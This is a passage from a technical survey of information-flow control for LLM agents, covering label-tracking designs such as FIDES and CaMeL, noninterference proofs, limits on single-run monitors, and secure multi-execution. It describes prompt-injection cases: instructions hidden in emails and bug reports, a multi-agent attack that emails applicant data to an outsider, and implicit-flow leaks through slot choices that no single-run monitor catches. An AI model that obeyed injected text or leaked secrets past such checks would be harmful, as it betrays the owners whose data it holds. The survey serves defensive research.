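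CIll failed on SERV because that processor handles one bit at a time. The shortest run that exposes a wrong guess can be close to 100 cycles long, so the bounded check often fails to reject the guess. An agent harness in which a fault appears only after many tool calls would be hard for the same reason. The calendar proof suggests that harnesses may also have an advantage, since its invariant follows from the purpose of the flag, which a model could read in the code. But Su and colleagues tested only hardware and properties of single runs, so they did not test whether models can find the invariants that noninterference needs.

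## What do agents that track labels guarantee?

The guarded calendar machine tracks secrecy with a single bit, its flag t. Researchers have built agents that track both secrecy and trust with full labels, and have tested them on realistic tasks. These agents' guarantee for secrets is weaker than noninterference, because their labels don't track every information flow.

### A context label that only rises

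Costa and colleagues describe the basic way to add taint tracking to the agent loop:

1. Every tool result arrives with a label, either for the whole result or for each field.
2. The harness adds the result to the context and replaces the context's label with the join of the old label and the new one.
3. Whatever the model produces next takes the context's label.
4. If the model requests a tool call, the harness compares the labels of the call and its arguments with the tool's policy. It runs the call only if they comply.

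The table shows the calendar assistant at work on the contact's email.

| Event | Label of the new item | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| the owner asks for a reply to the contact | trusted, public | trusted, public |
| the assistant reads the contact's email | untrusted, public | untrusted, public |
| the assistant reads Thursday's entry | trusted, secret | untrusted, secret |
| the assistant drafts a reply | untrusted, secret | untrusted, secret |

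The contact isn't allowed to read the calendar, so the harness blocks the reply. It would also block a later email that only gives the contact the office address, because the calendar entry is still in the context. Joining labels never removes a restriction, so the context's label can't become less restrictive. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent can never clear such a block by reading more data.

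They also show that the harness must check the label a call would produce before allowing the call. Suppose one tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it in the same call. The context is still public before the call, so checking only its current label would let the email out.

Labels that list who may read the data cause similar blocks. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. One, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who isn't allowed to see the sales figures yet. Once the agent has read both, only Alex is allowed to read what it writes, so it can't answer Marco without asking Alex, even if the answer doesn't mention sales. If Priya had copied Marco in, the agent could have replied to him without asking.

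APPA, a system by Kravchenko and colleagues, can avoid these blocks by letting the agent read sensitive data in a temporary branch with a copy of its context. The branch returns only one value from a fixed list, and the main context keeps its old label. An attacker's text can still make the branch return the wrong value, so someone has to decide whether to trust the answer. In tests, APPA completed 64.2% to 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs.

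### FIDES hides results in variables

FIDES and CaMeL, the best-known designs, both build on a pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) describes its two roles. A privileged model reads only trusted instructions and chooses the actions. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. The quarantined model's answers go into variables, which the privileged model can pass to tools by name without seeing their contents. An instruction hidden in an email can therefore corrupt a summary but can't make the agent call a tool.

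FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the usual step-by-step loop. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the label of each part with the context's label. Parts that would not raise the context's label stay visible to the model, and the rest go into variables with their own labels. When the model uses a variable in a tool call, the harness replaces it with the real contents. A call can therefore be trusted even if one of its arguments is not. For example, a policy can require a trusted recipient for a message but allow text from a web search.

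The planning model has two ways to learn about hidden data. It can inspect a variable, which reveals the contents and raises the context's label. It can also send a question to an isolated model and restrict the answer to yes or no, or to a fixed list. Suppose the owner says, "If the contact has asked for a meeting, add it to my calendar." FIDES can proceed as follows:

1. Read the email, whose text goes into a variable.
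2. Ask the isolated model whether the email requests a meeting, allowing only yes or no.
3. Inspect that answer.
4. Ask the isolated model to extract the time and the participants into a new variable.
5. Create the calendar event from that variable.

FIDES adds the type of a value to its label, so that a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted source but refuse free text. An attacker can still make the answer wrong, but can't fit an instruction into a single bit. Accepting the answer is a form of endorsement, and Garby and colleagues object that it is hard to audit, because a reviewer can't tell from one run whether an accepted value was harmless.

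Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025 on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| AgentDojo suite | No policy checks | Checks, with everything in the context | Checks, with FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Hiding data recovered part of the performance lost to the checks, except in the travel suite. The policies there let many tools run in an untrusted context, so the checks did not lower the basic agent's score. GPT-4o also struggled to use variables correctly. Using the stronger model o1 raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%.

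AgentDojo counted 160 successful attacks on the agent without checks, 23 on FIDES with its checks turned off, and 3 with them on. Costa and colleagues examined those three and concluded that none was a real breach of the policies. They had labelled a field as untrusted if AgentDojo contained an attack on it, which favoured this outcome. The experiment therefore shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but not what happens when a developer trusts the wrong source.

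FIDES looks better compared with asking a person to approve every consequential action. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) counted the AgentDojo tasks that agents running o3-mini finished without any approval.

| Agent | Tasks finished with no approval | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
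| labels, with everything in the context | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |

Kolluri and colleagues' own system, Prudentia, reached 59.1% by telling the planning model about the labels and policies so that it could plan around them. It can also ask the owner to endorse a hidden text once, so an email with a ten-item to-do list needs one approval instead of ten. They deliberately left out the equivalent for secrets, because whether to release private information depends on the situation. A person has to approve each such call.

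### CaMeL writes the whole program first

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, fixes the plan before any data arrives. The privileged model sees only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program, calling tools and the quarantined model where the program requires them. For the calendar assistant, the program might be:

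```
entry = read_calendar("Thursday")
if entry.busy:
    send_email(contact, "Thursday doesn't work.")
else:
    send_email(contact, "Thursday is free.")
```

The calendar's contents can decide which branch runs, but they can't add a third branch. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the interpreter also records where each value came from and who may read it. Policies are Python functions that receive a proposed tool call, its arguments and these records, and either allow or deny the call. In this program the choice of message depends on the calendar, so a policy that lets only the owner read calendar data would deny both emails. To send either one, the owner would need a policy that lets the contact know whether the slot is busy.

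Planning in advance requires developers to document the format of every tool's results, because the model needs these formats to write the plan. It also fails when the agent has to read something to find out that another action is needed. In such cases, FIDES can inspect the data and accept a more restrictive label.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises CaMeL's original AgentDojo result as stopping nearly all attacks while keeping task performance comparable. Garby and colleagues report that two attacks succeeded in that evaluation. In one, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had written the file. In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review word for word, which AgentDojo's scoring wrongly counted as obedience.

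The policies account for much of the drop in task completion. When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, it completed 66.7% of them without policies and 37.5% with them. In the latest results, from October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues left the policies off, divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents, and attacked each model 949 times per configuration.

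| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in every agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Newer models resist these attacks without CaMeL, so it has little to improve on in this benchmark. But Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against treating GPT-5.5's record of zero successful attacks here as immunity, since participants in a large public competition successfully attacked every frontier model tested. On AssetOpsBench, a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average. The drop was 13.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which suggests that better models write better plans.

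All the attacks that got past CaMeL exploited the boundary between agents. In one demonstration, a coordinating agent fetched data on job applicants through a database agent, had the quarantined model summarise it, and put the summary into its instructions to a notification agent. The notification agent treated those instructions as its user's request, so its privileged model read them. The instructions included a line that the attacker had planted in the database, and the agent emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

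Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that if agents can pass tool results to one another in their instructions, any system with two or more agents and one untrusted tool has this weakness, even if CaMeL protects each agent separately. Their remedy is to send data through a separate channel that the receiving agent's privileged model never sees. With this change, no attack in the benchmark succeeded.

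### What the theorems cover

FIDES has a noninterference theorem for integrity, which guarantees that untrusted data can't affect anything labeled trusted. Garby and colleagues note that the theorem applies to one particular agent loop, though with any set of tools. A policy that lets the agent act on yes-or-no answers from untrusted text gives up part of this guarantee by design.

For confidentiality, FIDES guarantees only explicit secrecy. Consider a run that starts from stored data d, and let g be the combined effect of its steps on that data. Explicit secrecy requires that

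if d and d′ agree on everything public, then g(d) and g(d′) also agree on everything public.

Explicit secrecy fixes the steps of the run and changes only the secret, so it compares g(d) with g(d′). But with a different secret, the agent might have taken different steps, with a combined effect g′. Noninterference accounts for this by comparing g(d) with g′(d′). Explicit secrecy therefore rules out copying a secret into a public place, but not revealing it through the choice of action.

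The leak through the calendar machine's ACK action falls into this gap. ACK has no arguments, so there is no secret data for the confidentiality check to block. A run with ACK always sends the same text, and a run with THINK in its place sends nothing, so both satisfy explicit secrecy even if the model's choice between them depends on the entry. An agent that chooses among eight fixed messages can reveal three bits with each one.

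Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property because, they argue, full noninterference would amount to forbidding every outwardly visible action after any tool call that might read a secret, as the flag t does. The theorem also assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input, and it does not cover timing or the length of network messages.

CaMeL has no comparable theorem, and Debenedetti and colleagues call formalising it a "crucial direction" for further work. Its design aims for what Peters-Gill and colleagues define as control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent only follows a plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information. The plan may contain branches, so untrusted data can still influence what the agent does, which noninterference would forbid. Control-flow integrity also does not limit where secrets go, which depends on the policies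 and on whether the interpreter's labels are correct.

### The branch that does not run

CaMeL's interpreter does handle the simplest implicit flow. If a program sends a message inside a branch whose condition depends on a secret, the interpreter treats the sending as secret too and can block it. But Garby and colleagues found that it misses a less direct version, which Fenton described in 1974 and Denning later made well known. Adapted to the calendar, it looks like this:

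```
marker = True
interview = True
if entry.is_interview:
    marker = False
if marker:
    interview = False
if interview:
    send_acknowledgement()
```

The interpreter raises a variable's label only when the program actually assigns to it. Both variables start out public.

| Condition | Thursday is an interview | Thursday is a dentist's appointment |
|---|---|---|
| `entry.is_interview` | true, so `marker` becomes False and secret | false, so `marker` stays True and public |
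| `marker` | false, so `interview` stays True and public | true, so `interview` becomes False and public |
| `interview` | true, so the program sends the message | false, so the program sends nothing |

In the interview run, the second condition is secret, but its branch doesn't run, so the interpreter never updates the label of `interview`. The final condition is therefore labeled public, and the agent sends the message. The contact receives it exactly when the entry is an interview, so the message leaks the secret even though no label shows a leak.

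The standard remedy, from Austin and Flanagan (2009), is for the interpreter to stop the run if a program tries to assign to a public variable inside a branch that depends on a secret. The interview run then stops at `marker = False`, and the dentist run finishes without sending anything, so the contact sees nothing in either case.

The rule also stops harmless programs. For example, a program might set a public variable, `reminder`, to "print CV" if the entry is an interview, and show the reminder only to the owner. The run stops at the assignment even though nothing would have reached an outsider. The programmer, or the model that writes the program, can avoid this by marking `reminder` as secret at the start, but must foresee the need. A secret can still determine whether a run finishes. Code outside the tracked interpreter can reopen a leak, for example by restarting stopped programs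 and reacting to each outcome.

Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL's interpreter treats text as trusted if the program builds it by inserting untrusted values into a string. The interpreter fails to track an ordinary copy here, so a better rule for branches would not fix the error. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues reported that their extension of CaMeL still misses some implicit flows because it uses the same interpreter.

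### Labels in products

Label tracking has reached products, but only as an experimental option. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) announced that FIDES was part of the core package of Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents. By default, FIDES hides untrusted tool results in variables and sends questions about them to a separate model that has no tools.

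Microsoft's example is an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. A report contains a hidden instruction to read a file of secret keys and post it as a public comment. The agent may read the file, but doing so makes its context private, so the framework blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it.

Developers have to label each data source, and the framework treats unlabeled tools as trusted and public. If a developer forgets to label the tool that reads the calendar, the checks will let the assistant send the calendar's contents to anyone. Microsoft has asked users whether the default should be stricter.

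GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, also has an experimental setting that tracks a context label. Its built-in policies cover only some of the tools for working with GitHub. The labels for GitHub data are coarse. Files and issues from public repositories count as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories count as private and trusted. If someone copied an attacker's text into a private repository, the text would therefore count as trusted.

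## Can a monitor that sees one run at a time catch every leak?

Label checks, approval prompts and rules about the order of tool calls use only information from the run in which an action occurs. Some leaks cannot be detected from a single run, because they consist of a difference between what the agent did and what it would have done with a different secret.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to the calendar assistant. The owner asks a scheduling assistant to find a time for a team meeting. It may share which slots are free, but not why the others are busy. Slots 10 and 11 are free, and another slot is taken. The assistant offers slot 10 if an ordinary meeting fills the taken slot, and slot 11 if a confidential interview does. Each offer names a free slot and mentions nothing private, but a contact who knows how the assistant chooses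 can work out why the other slot is busy. This pattern could come from an injected instruction or from an unintended quirk in how the assistant breaks ties.

### What a monitor can enforce

The limits of monitors were a research topic long before AI agents. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considers mechanisms that watch a program's steps and stop it just before it would break a policy, as firewalls and operating-system access checks do. Such a mechanism has only the steps taken so far to go on, so it can enforce a policy only if the policy meets these conditions:

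- It judges each run on its own.
- It never allows a run whose beginning it forbids, because the program might stop at that point.
- It rejects every bad run after finitely many steps.

Policies that meet all of them are safety properties, such as access control. Noninterference fails the first condition.

A monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter policy that also forbids some harmless runs. The flag t in the guarded calendar machine works this way. Compilers and theorem provers are not limited to one run at a time, because they analyse the program itself and so can cover all its runs. Induction could therefore prove noninterference for the calendar machine, although no monitor can enforce exactly that property.

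### The purpose condition

Pandey and colleagues apply this reasoning to agents whose guards approve or reject each tool call separately. They divide what the owner has authorised into requirements about intent, purpose, provenance, consent and delegation. For example, consent limits how much the agent may disclose in total, and delegation requires a fresh check before the agent uses borrowed authority. An agent can violate any of these requirements through a series of calls that each pass their own check. A single-run monitor with enough information can catch every such violation except those of purpose, but it can't catch some forbidden data flows without also raising false alarms.

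For a run t, let low(t) be the public inputs, including the declared purpose, hi(t) the private context and obs(t) what the agent discloses. The function D extracts the part of the context that the purpose authorises, and α extracts the aspects of the disclosure that the policy cares about. For the scheduling assistant, D gives whether each slot is free or busy. The function α keeps the slots offered, any reason given, the level of detail and the recipient. A system satisfies the purpose condition if, for all its runs t and t′,

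low(t) = low(t′) ∧ D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)) → α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).

If two runs have the same public inputs and agree on everything the purpose authorises, they must disclose the same information. Offering slot 10 in one run and slot 11 in the other breaks this condition, because the request and the free slots are the same in both.

The main theorem concerns monitors that see one run at a time and never raise a false alarm. It states that such a monitor detects no violation of the purpose condition at all. The proof is short:

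1. Take any run t, and imagine a system that can produce only this run.
2. The only pair of runs to compare is t with itself, and t discloses the same thing as itself, so the system satisfies the condition.
3. An alarm on t would therefore be a false alarm, so the monitor must accept t.
4. Since t could be any run, the monitor accepts every run.

The argument holds however the monitor decides and however much of the run it records, so using a more capable model as the monitor would not help. But the theorem uses a strict definition of false alarm, which includes any alarm on a run that a compliant assistant could have produced. A monitor that knew the assistant nearly always offers slot 10 might reasonably be suspicious of slot 11, but its alarm would count as false because a compliant assistant could also offer slot 11.

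The theorem matters only if the agent still has a choice once the authorised facts are fixed. Pandey and colleagues prove that single-run monitoring is enough if the other checks remove that choice. For example, a harness could require the assistant to offer the earliest free slot. A monitor can check this rule in one run by comparing the offer with the free slots, and an assistant that follows it offers slot 10 regardless of why the busy slot is taken. The owner loses some flexibility.

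### Agents that choose at random

A language model may offer different slots in two runs with identical inputs. Under the purpose condition, this would be a violation, even though a random choice unconnected to the secret reveals nothing. Pandey and colleagues therefore use a weaker condition for such agents, which requires only that the probability of each disclosure not depend on the rest of the context once the public inputs and the authorised facts are fixed.

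No monitor can tell from one run whether an assistant's offers reveal a secret. Suppose it sees an offer of slot 11. The offer could come from a safe assistant that tosses a coin between the free slots, or from one that offers slot 11 only on days with an interview. The monitor must give both the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them. *AgentTell* (2026), a benchmark for browser agents, distinguishes a leak, in which an agent takes the action that matches the secret it holds, from a channel, which is a pattern across many sessions, because a single match may only reflect a fixed preference.

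If an agent is deterministic, two runs that disclose different things prove a violation, but if it is random, the difference may be due to chance. More runs make the evidence stronger but never conclusive, because for any finite number of runs there is a safe agent and a leaky one whose behaviour is too similar to tell apart reliably. Smaller leaks take more runs to detect.

### How AL-SYNTH constructs a leak

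Pandey and colleagues built a tool called AL-SYNTH that finds failures of all these kinds automatically, without using a language model. The user supplies a small model of the agent's actions and a policy. AL-SYNTH then writes a bounded model-checking formula in which every action passes its local check but the policy fails, and passes it to a solver. For the purpose condition, the formula contains two copies of the system, a and b, and requires

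low(a) = low(b) ∧ D(hi(a)) = D(hi(b)) ∧ α(obs(a)) ≠ α(obs(b)).

The tool tries runs in order of length, so the first failure it finds is the shortest. For the scheduling assistant, this is a pair of three-step runs in which the assistant collects the calendar data, aggregates it and reports a slot. The formula can also require the runs to pass every check that a particular monitor could make. Any solution is then a failure that this monitor would miss.

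The researchers checked the solver against an exhaustive oracle, a program that tries every possible run up to the bound using a separate definition of the actions. For each kind of failure, they confirmed that every run the solver found was a real failure, and that the solver and the oracle found the same complete set of failing runs and the same shortest length. This check guards against mistakes in the formula, but it can't show that the model resembles a deployed agent, and it works only for models small enough to search exhaustively.

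Search times are available for one model with 11 actions, in which the agent gradually exceeds the owner's consent. Finding the shortest failure took 0.02 to 0.07 seconds for runs of up to 12 steps. Listing every failure took 0.02 seconds at three steps, where there was one failure, and 118 seconds at seven steps, where there were 29,337. A failure of consent shows up in a single run, so these times don't predict how long a search for pairs of runs would take on a realistic agent.

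### What guards and model judges missed

Pandey and colleagues also compared six existing guard designs, crediting each with the strongest monitoring that its published description supports. Asking a person to approve each tool call caught none of eight kinds of failure, CaMeL caught five, and FIDES and a similar system called SAFEFLOW each caught seven. No design compared two runs, so none caught the leak through the choice of slot. The researchers did not run the guards, and bugs could make the real systems worse than these scores suggest. Even if they had, no guard could have caught the slot leak without also raising false alarms.

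One experiment used a small scheduling workflow built with LangGraph, a common agent framework. Its guard checked tool permissions, purpose labels, data sources and consent. The guard approved all three steps in each of two runs, although the assistant offered slot 10 in one and slot 11 in the other.

In a further experiment in June 2026, nine language models each judged ten versions of the scheduling scenario three times, seeing one step at a time.

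| What the judge saw | Trials flagged, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| the leaking runs, step by step | 0 for eight models; 3 for Kimi-K2.6 |
| harmless runs that offer the same slot, step by step | 0 for seven models; 2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro; 1 for Kimi-K2.6 |
| an obvious breach, forwarding data to an outsider | 30 for all nine |
| the two leaking runs side by side | 30 for eight models; 17 for Llama-4-Maverick |

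The other judges were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3, Qwen3.7-max and Qwen3-30B. Later models may do better when shown both runs, but the theorem holds whichever model is the judge. Kimi-K2.6 flagged leaking steps at close to the rate it flagged harmless ones, so its few alarms probably reflect general caution. The side-by-side result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers did not show the judges pairs of harmless runs. A judge that flagged every pair would also have scored 30 out of 30.

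A monitor can detect some failures from a single run even when each step was approved individually. In 22 of 60 runs, Qwen3-30B, acting as a calendar agent, disclosed more in total than the owner had consented to. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, it still did so in 20 runs, a difference that chance could easily explain. A guard that counted past disclosures reduced the number to 0 and blocked no harmless runs. Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

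### Do agents leak this way in practice?

Pandey and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 80 scheduling runs, keeping the free slots fixed and varying only the hidden reason for the busy one. They observed no leaks, which puts the leak rate per run below 3.7% with 95% confidence. An earlier analysis of the same data had reported a significant leak. The researchers then read the raw outputs and found that the agent had offered identical slots in both conditions, but their software had counted a word that happened to differ. That word was irrelevant to the policy, so a correct α would have ignored it.

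*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) reports a similar problem. It compares 244 pairs of runs that differed only in a secret and in which no judge had found a disclosure. After five steps, a simple classifier could tell the runs apart 56.6% of the time, significantly more often than chance. The paper traces this to how the data was assembled, since a real effect of the secret should not have favoured one arbitrarily chosen member of each pair.

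Other agents do leak. *Indistinguishable Agents* (He, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested a shopping agent based on Qwen3-8B, which was given private facts that its task did not require and talked to a store's sales assistant. The researchers changed only those facts and asked a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to tell from what the store saw which version was which. It was right about 78% of the time, against 50% for guessing. In runs where a judge had found no disclosure, it was still right 61% to 65% of the time. The agent had often replaced a private fact with a vague phrase, such as "a personal transition" for a spouse's gender transition. Sonnet is a stronger model, but it also had an easier task, because nobody asked it about the owner's circumstances.

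### Living with false alarms, or comparing runs

By the theorem, a designer who wants to detect these leaks must accept false alarms or compare runs, either offline or while the agent works. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, calculates how well a single-run monitor can do if it may make mistakes. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks it blocks and the share of clean runs it approves, is at most

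½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁).

Here P₀ is the probability distribution of clean runs and P₁ is that of leaking runs. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they never overlap. A single-run monitor can do better than guess only to the extent that the two distributions differ. Suppose interviews and ordinary meetings are equally common. A leaking assistant that offers slot 11 for interviews and slot 10 for ordinary meetings makes each offer half the time, and so does a safe assistant that picks the slot by tossing a coin. TV is then 0, so no single-run monitor can do better than guess.

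Real monitors often fall short of this limit. Xu asked nine models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4, whether a shared server had given one customer another customer's data. Even when every leaked value was obviously the wrong type, such as a blood group in place of an address, the models averaged 60.9%, while a 20-line program scored 100%. Telling seven of them to check the type raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. Better instructions can therefore fix much of the shortfall, but only for leaks visible in a single run.

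Offline audits before release, like the one of Claude Sonnet 4.6, can reveal a general tendency to leak, but they don't protect any particular run afterwards. They also cover only the secrets and tasks the auditor tries.

While the agent works, a monitor can instead rerun it with a different secret. Two existing guards use reruns against prompt injection. *MELON* (2025) replaces the user's task with a neutral one and raises an alarm if the agent still makes a similar tool call, because the instruction for that call probably came from the data. *AgentSentry* (2026) replays a step without side effects, masking the user's input, cleaning the tool results, or both. A guard against leaks would have to raise an alarm when the runs differ, and its reruns would also have to avoid side effects such as sending real emails.

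Xu's experiments show that the second run has to be real. Models told to imagine it and compare scored 50.4%. With an actual second run they scored 65.8%, or 90.0% if they were told how to compare the two. The instructions also have to specify what to compare. When the models compared only the requested field, they caught 99.7% of leaks there but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the answer. When they looked for any difference, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but flagged 75.7% of clean runs. In the purpose condition, α represents this choice of what to compare, which takes human judgment.

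Random variation makes the comparison harder. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) suggests measuring how often a result changes when only chance differs between runs, and treating only changes beyond that rate as evidence. Over a long task, the two runs may also diverge so far that comparing them means little. TightLip, an older guard for Linux, had this problem. It ran a second copy of a program with the secrets removed from its files and compared what the two copies did. After the first difference, it had to treat all further output as secret.

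### Computing the reply from permitted data alone

Secure multi-execution doesn't need to detect leaks, because each output comes from a run that never receives secrets its recipient isn't allowed to see. *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution* (Devriese and Piessens, 2010) describes running a program once for each security level. Each run receives default values in place of inputs above its level, and only its outputs at that level take effect. With two levels, the calendar assistant would run once without the private calendar and once with it. The contact would receive only what the first run sends, and the owner's private notes would come from the second.

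Devriese and Piessens prove that any program satisfies noninterference under multi-execution, even against an observer who measures its timing, if the runs at lower levels finish first. They also prove that if a program already satisfied noninterference and finishes, its output stays the same. A monitor can't offer both guarantees, but multi-execution can because it changes what a leaking program does instead of stopping it. For instance, a web page that sends private data to a statistics service would still send its request, but with default values in place of the data.

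The main drawback is the extra computation. In tests with JavaScript programs and two levels, running the two copies one after the other took roughly twice as long or longer for most programs. Running them in parallel added 2% to 25% to the time but used 50% to 100% more memory. A program that spent most of its time waiting for input and output ran faster. For an agent, the extra run would mean paying for more model calls.

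Plain multi-execution is too strict for the calendar assistant, because a run without the calendar can't tell whether Thursday is free. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld (2013), in *Secure Multi-Execution*, extended the method to handle declassification. Pandey and colleagues propose a version for agents in which the model writes each message from the authorised facts alone, which for the calendar assistant are the free and busy slots. The choice between slots 10 and 11 then can't depend on the interview, even if an attacker has misled the model. This version needs an extra run, and the assistant can't use the hidden facts to help the user, for example by leaving a gap after the interview.

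Devriese and Piessens proved their theorems for programs without randomness. They saw no fundamental obstacle to including it, but thought a formal proof would be a considerable challenge. With a language model, the two runs might also disagree by chance, so the restricted run might offer the contact slot 10 while the full run writes slot 11 in the owner's notes. A harness could prevent this by showing the full run what the restricted run has sent, which is allowed because public information may flow to secret places. Devriese and Piessens use the same idea for inputs, letting runs at higher security levels reuse what lower runs have already read.

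*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) considers combining secure multi-execution with label tracking and a fresh start for each request. To protect against a malicious third-party tool, this combination would still require every tool to declare, before reading anything, where it can send data. If the harness instead grouped the runs by the servers the tool actually contacts, each call could leak one bit. Labels would also have to cover anything the tool stores between calls.

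The number of levels can also be a problem. Algehed and Flanagan (2020), in *Transparent IFC Enforcement*, study methods that treat the program as a black box, guarantee noninterference and leave secure programs unchanged. They prove that the running time of every such method grows exponentially with the number of people whose data the policy distinguishes. If any group of people can share data that others may not see, 20 people give 2²⁰, or about a million, possible levels. An assistant that knows it is answering one contact needs only one restricted run for that reply, but an assistant that chooses its recipients as it runs doesn't have that advantage.

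## Which agent runtimes have been proved secure, and under what assumptions?

The runtime is the part of a harness that executes an agent's actions. The label-tracking runtimes described earlier give only partial guarantees. CaMeL has no theorem, and FIDES's theorem for secrets allows leaks through the choice of action. Garby and colleagues proved a noninterference theorem for LLMbda, their language for writing agents. It is stronger and also covers code that a model writes during the run. Three other projects offer machine-checked proofs about agents, but none proves in general that secrets stay secret.

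### Conversations with labels

LLMbda extends the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language built from functions, with four operations on a conversation with a model.

| Operation | Effect |
|---|---|
| `send e` | adds the value of e to the conversation as a prompt |
| `recv` | samples the model's reply, adds it to the conversation and runs it as code |
| `fork e` | runs e on a copy of the conversation, then returns to the original |
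| `clear` | empties the conversation |

The shorthand `@e` sends e and receives the reply. Every value carries a label made up of the marks "untrusted" and "secret". The conversation also has a label, which combines the marks of every message sent in it. The interpreter runs each reply as code under the conversation's label, so everything the reply computes carries at least that label. This includes a plain answer such as "busy", which is the simplest kind of code. The labeling allows for the possibility that the model may have copied a secret into its reply, so the interpreter never has to check whether it did.

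A calendar assistant could use these operations to write the owner a private note and the contact a reply:

```
let entry = ["S"]:"Thursday 2pm: job interview" in
let note = fork (let _ = clear in
                 @("Suggest how to prepare: " + entry)) in
@"Write the contact a short, polite reply."
```

The mark `["S"]` makes the entry secret.

| Step | Label of the current conversation |
|---|---|
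| `fork` copies the conversation and `clear` empties the copy | public |
| the program sends the entry in the copy | secret |
| the model's suggestion arrives and becomes `note`, which is secret | secret |
| `fork` ends and the original conversation returns | public |
| the model writes the reply to the contact | public |

The reply is public because the model wrote it in a conversation that never contained the entry. Without `fork` and `clear`, the entry would still be in the conversation, the reply would be secret, and an email tool that accepts only public text would stop the program. CaMeL and FIDES build this isolation into their architecture. In LLMbda, the quarantined model is a short library function made from `fork`, `clear` and `@`, which a program can call anywhere.

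A secret could also leak through whether a message is in the conversation. In one of Garby and colleagues' examples, a program asks the model to remember that x is false. If a secret is true, the program then tells the model to set x to true, and finally it asks for x. The interpreter stops the run at the second message, because code that depends on a secret may not write to a public conversation. CaMeL's interpreter lacks this rule, so it misses the leak through a branch that doesn't run.

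### Noninterference when some runs never finish

LLMbda's theorem concerns two starting points that differ only inside values whose labels an observer may not see. The results should look the same to that observer. The comparison is complicated because the model's replies are random, so the theorem has to compare probabilities, and because a run may loop forever or a label check may stop it before it finishes.

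Let μ(r) be the probability that a run finishes with a result that looks like r to the observer. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability that the run doesn't finish. Garby and colleagues prove a termination-insensitive property, which lets a secret influence whether a run finishes but nothing else. For a deterministic program, if two runs that differ only in the secret both finish, their results look the same to the observer.

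Garby and colleagues tried the obvious definition for random replies, which compares probabilities among finished runs only, and found that it was wrong. For example, suppose the scheduling assistant chooses between offering slot 10 and slot 11 by asking the model to toss a coin. If the slot is 10 and the hidden entry is an interview, the assistant then tries to write to the public conversation, and the interpreter stops it.

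| Result | Entry is an interview | Entry is an ordinary meeting |
|---|---|---|
| offers slot 10 | 0 | ½ |
| offers slot 11 | ½ | ½ |
| doesn't finish | ½ | 0 |

Among finished runs, the assistant always offers slot 11 if the entry is an interview, but only half the time otherwise, so the obvious definition would reject this program. Yet the secret affects only whether a run finishes. For either result of the coin toss, the runs with and without an interview offer the same slot unless one of them stops early. LLMbda's label checks produce programs like this, so no theorem using the obvious definition could hold for the whole language.

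The definition that works calls two distributions μ and ν compatible if some third distribution ω, with a total of at most 1, satisfies

μ(r) ≤ ω(r) and ν(r) ≤ ω(r), for every result r.

Informally, ω describes what could have happened if more runs had finished. In the example, ω gives each slot a probability of ½, so the distributions are compatible. An assistant that always offered slot 11 for interviews and slot 10 for ordinary meetings would fail, because ω would have to give both slots a probability of 1.

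The main theorem is that identical-looking starting points always lead to compatible distributions. Garby and colleagues derived the definition from a general method by Hunt, Sands and Stucki, then found that Smith and Alpízar had proposed essentially the same property for randomized programs in 2011. If every run finishes, compatible distributions are equal, so the secret has no influence.

Compatibility also limits how much a secret can change the results. Since ω adds up to at most 1, it exceeds μ by no more in total than the probability that μ's runs don't finish, and the same holds for ν. Writing these two probabilities as div(μ) and div(ν), it follows that

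½ Σ |μ(r) − ν(r)| ≤ ½ (div(μ) + div(ν)).

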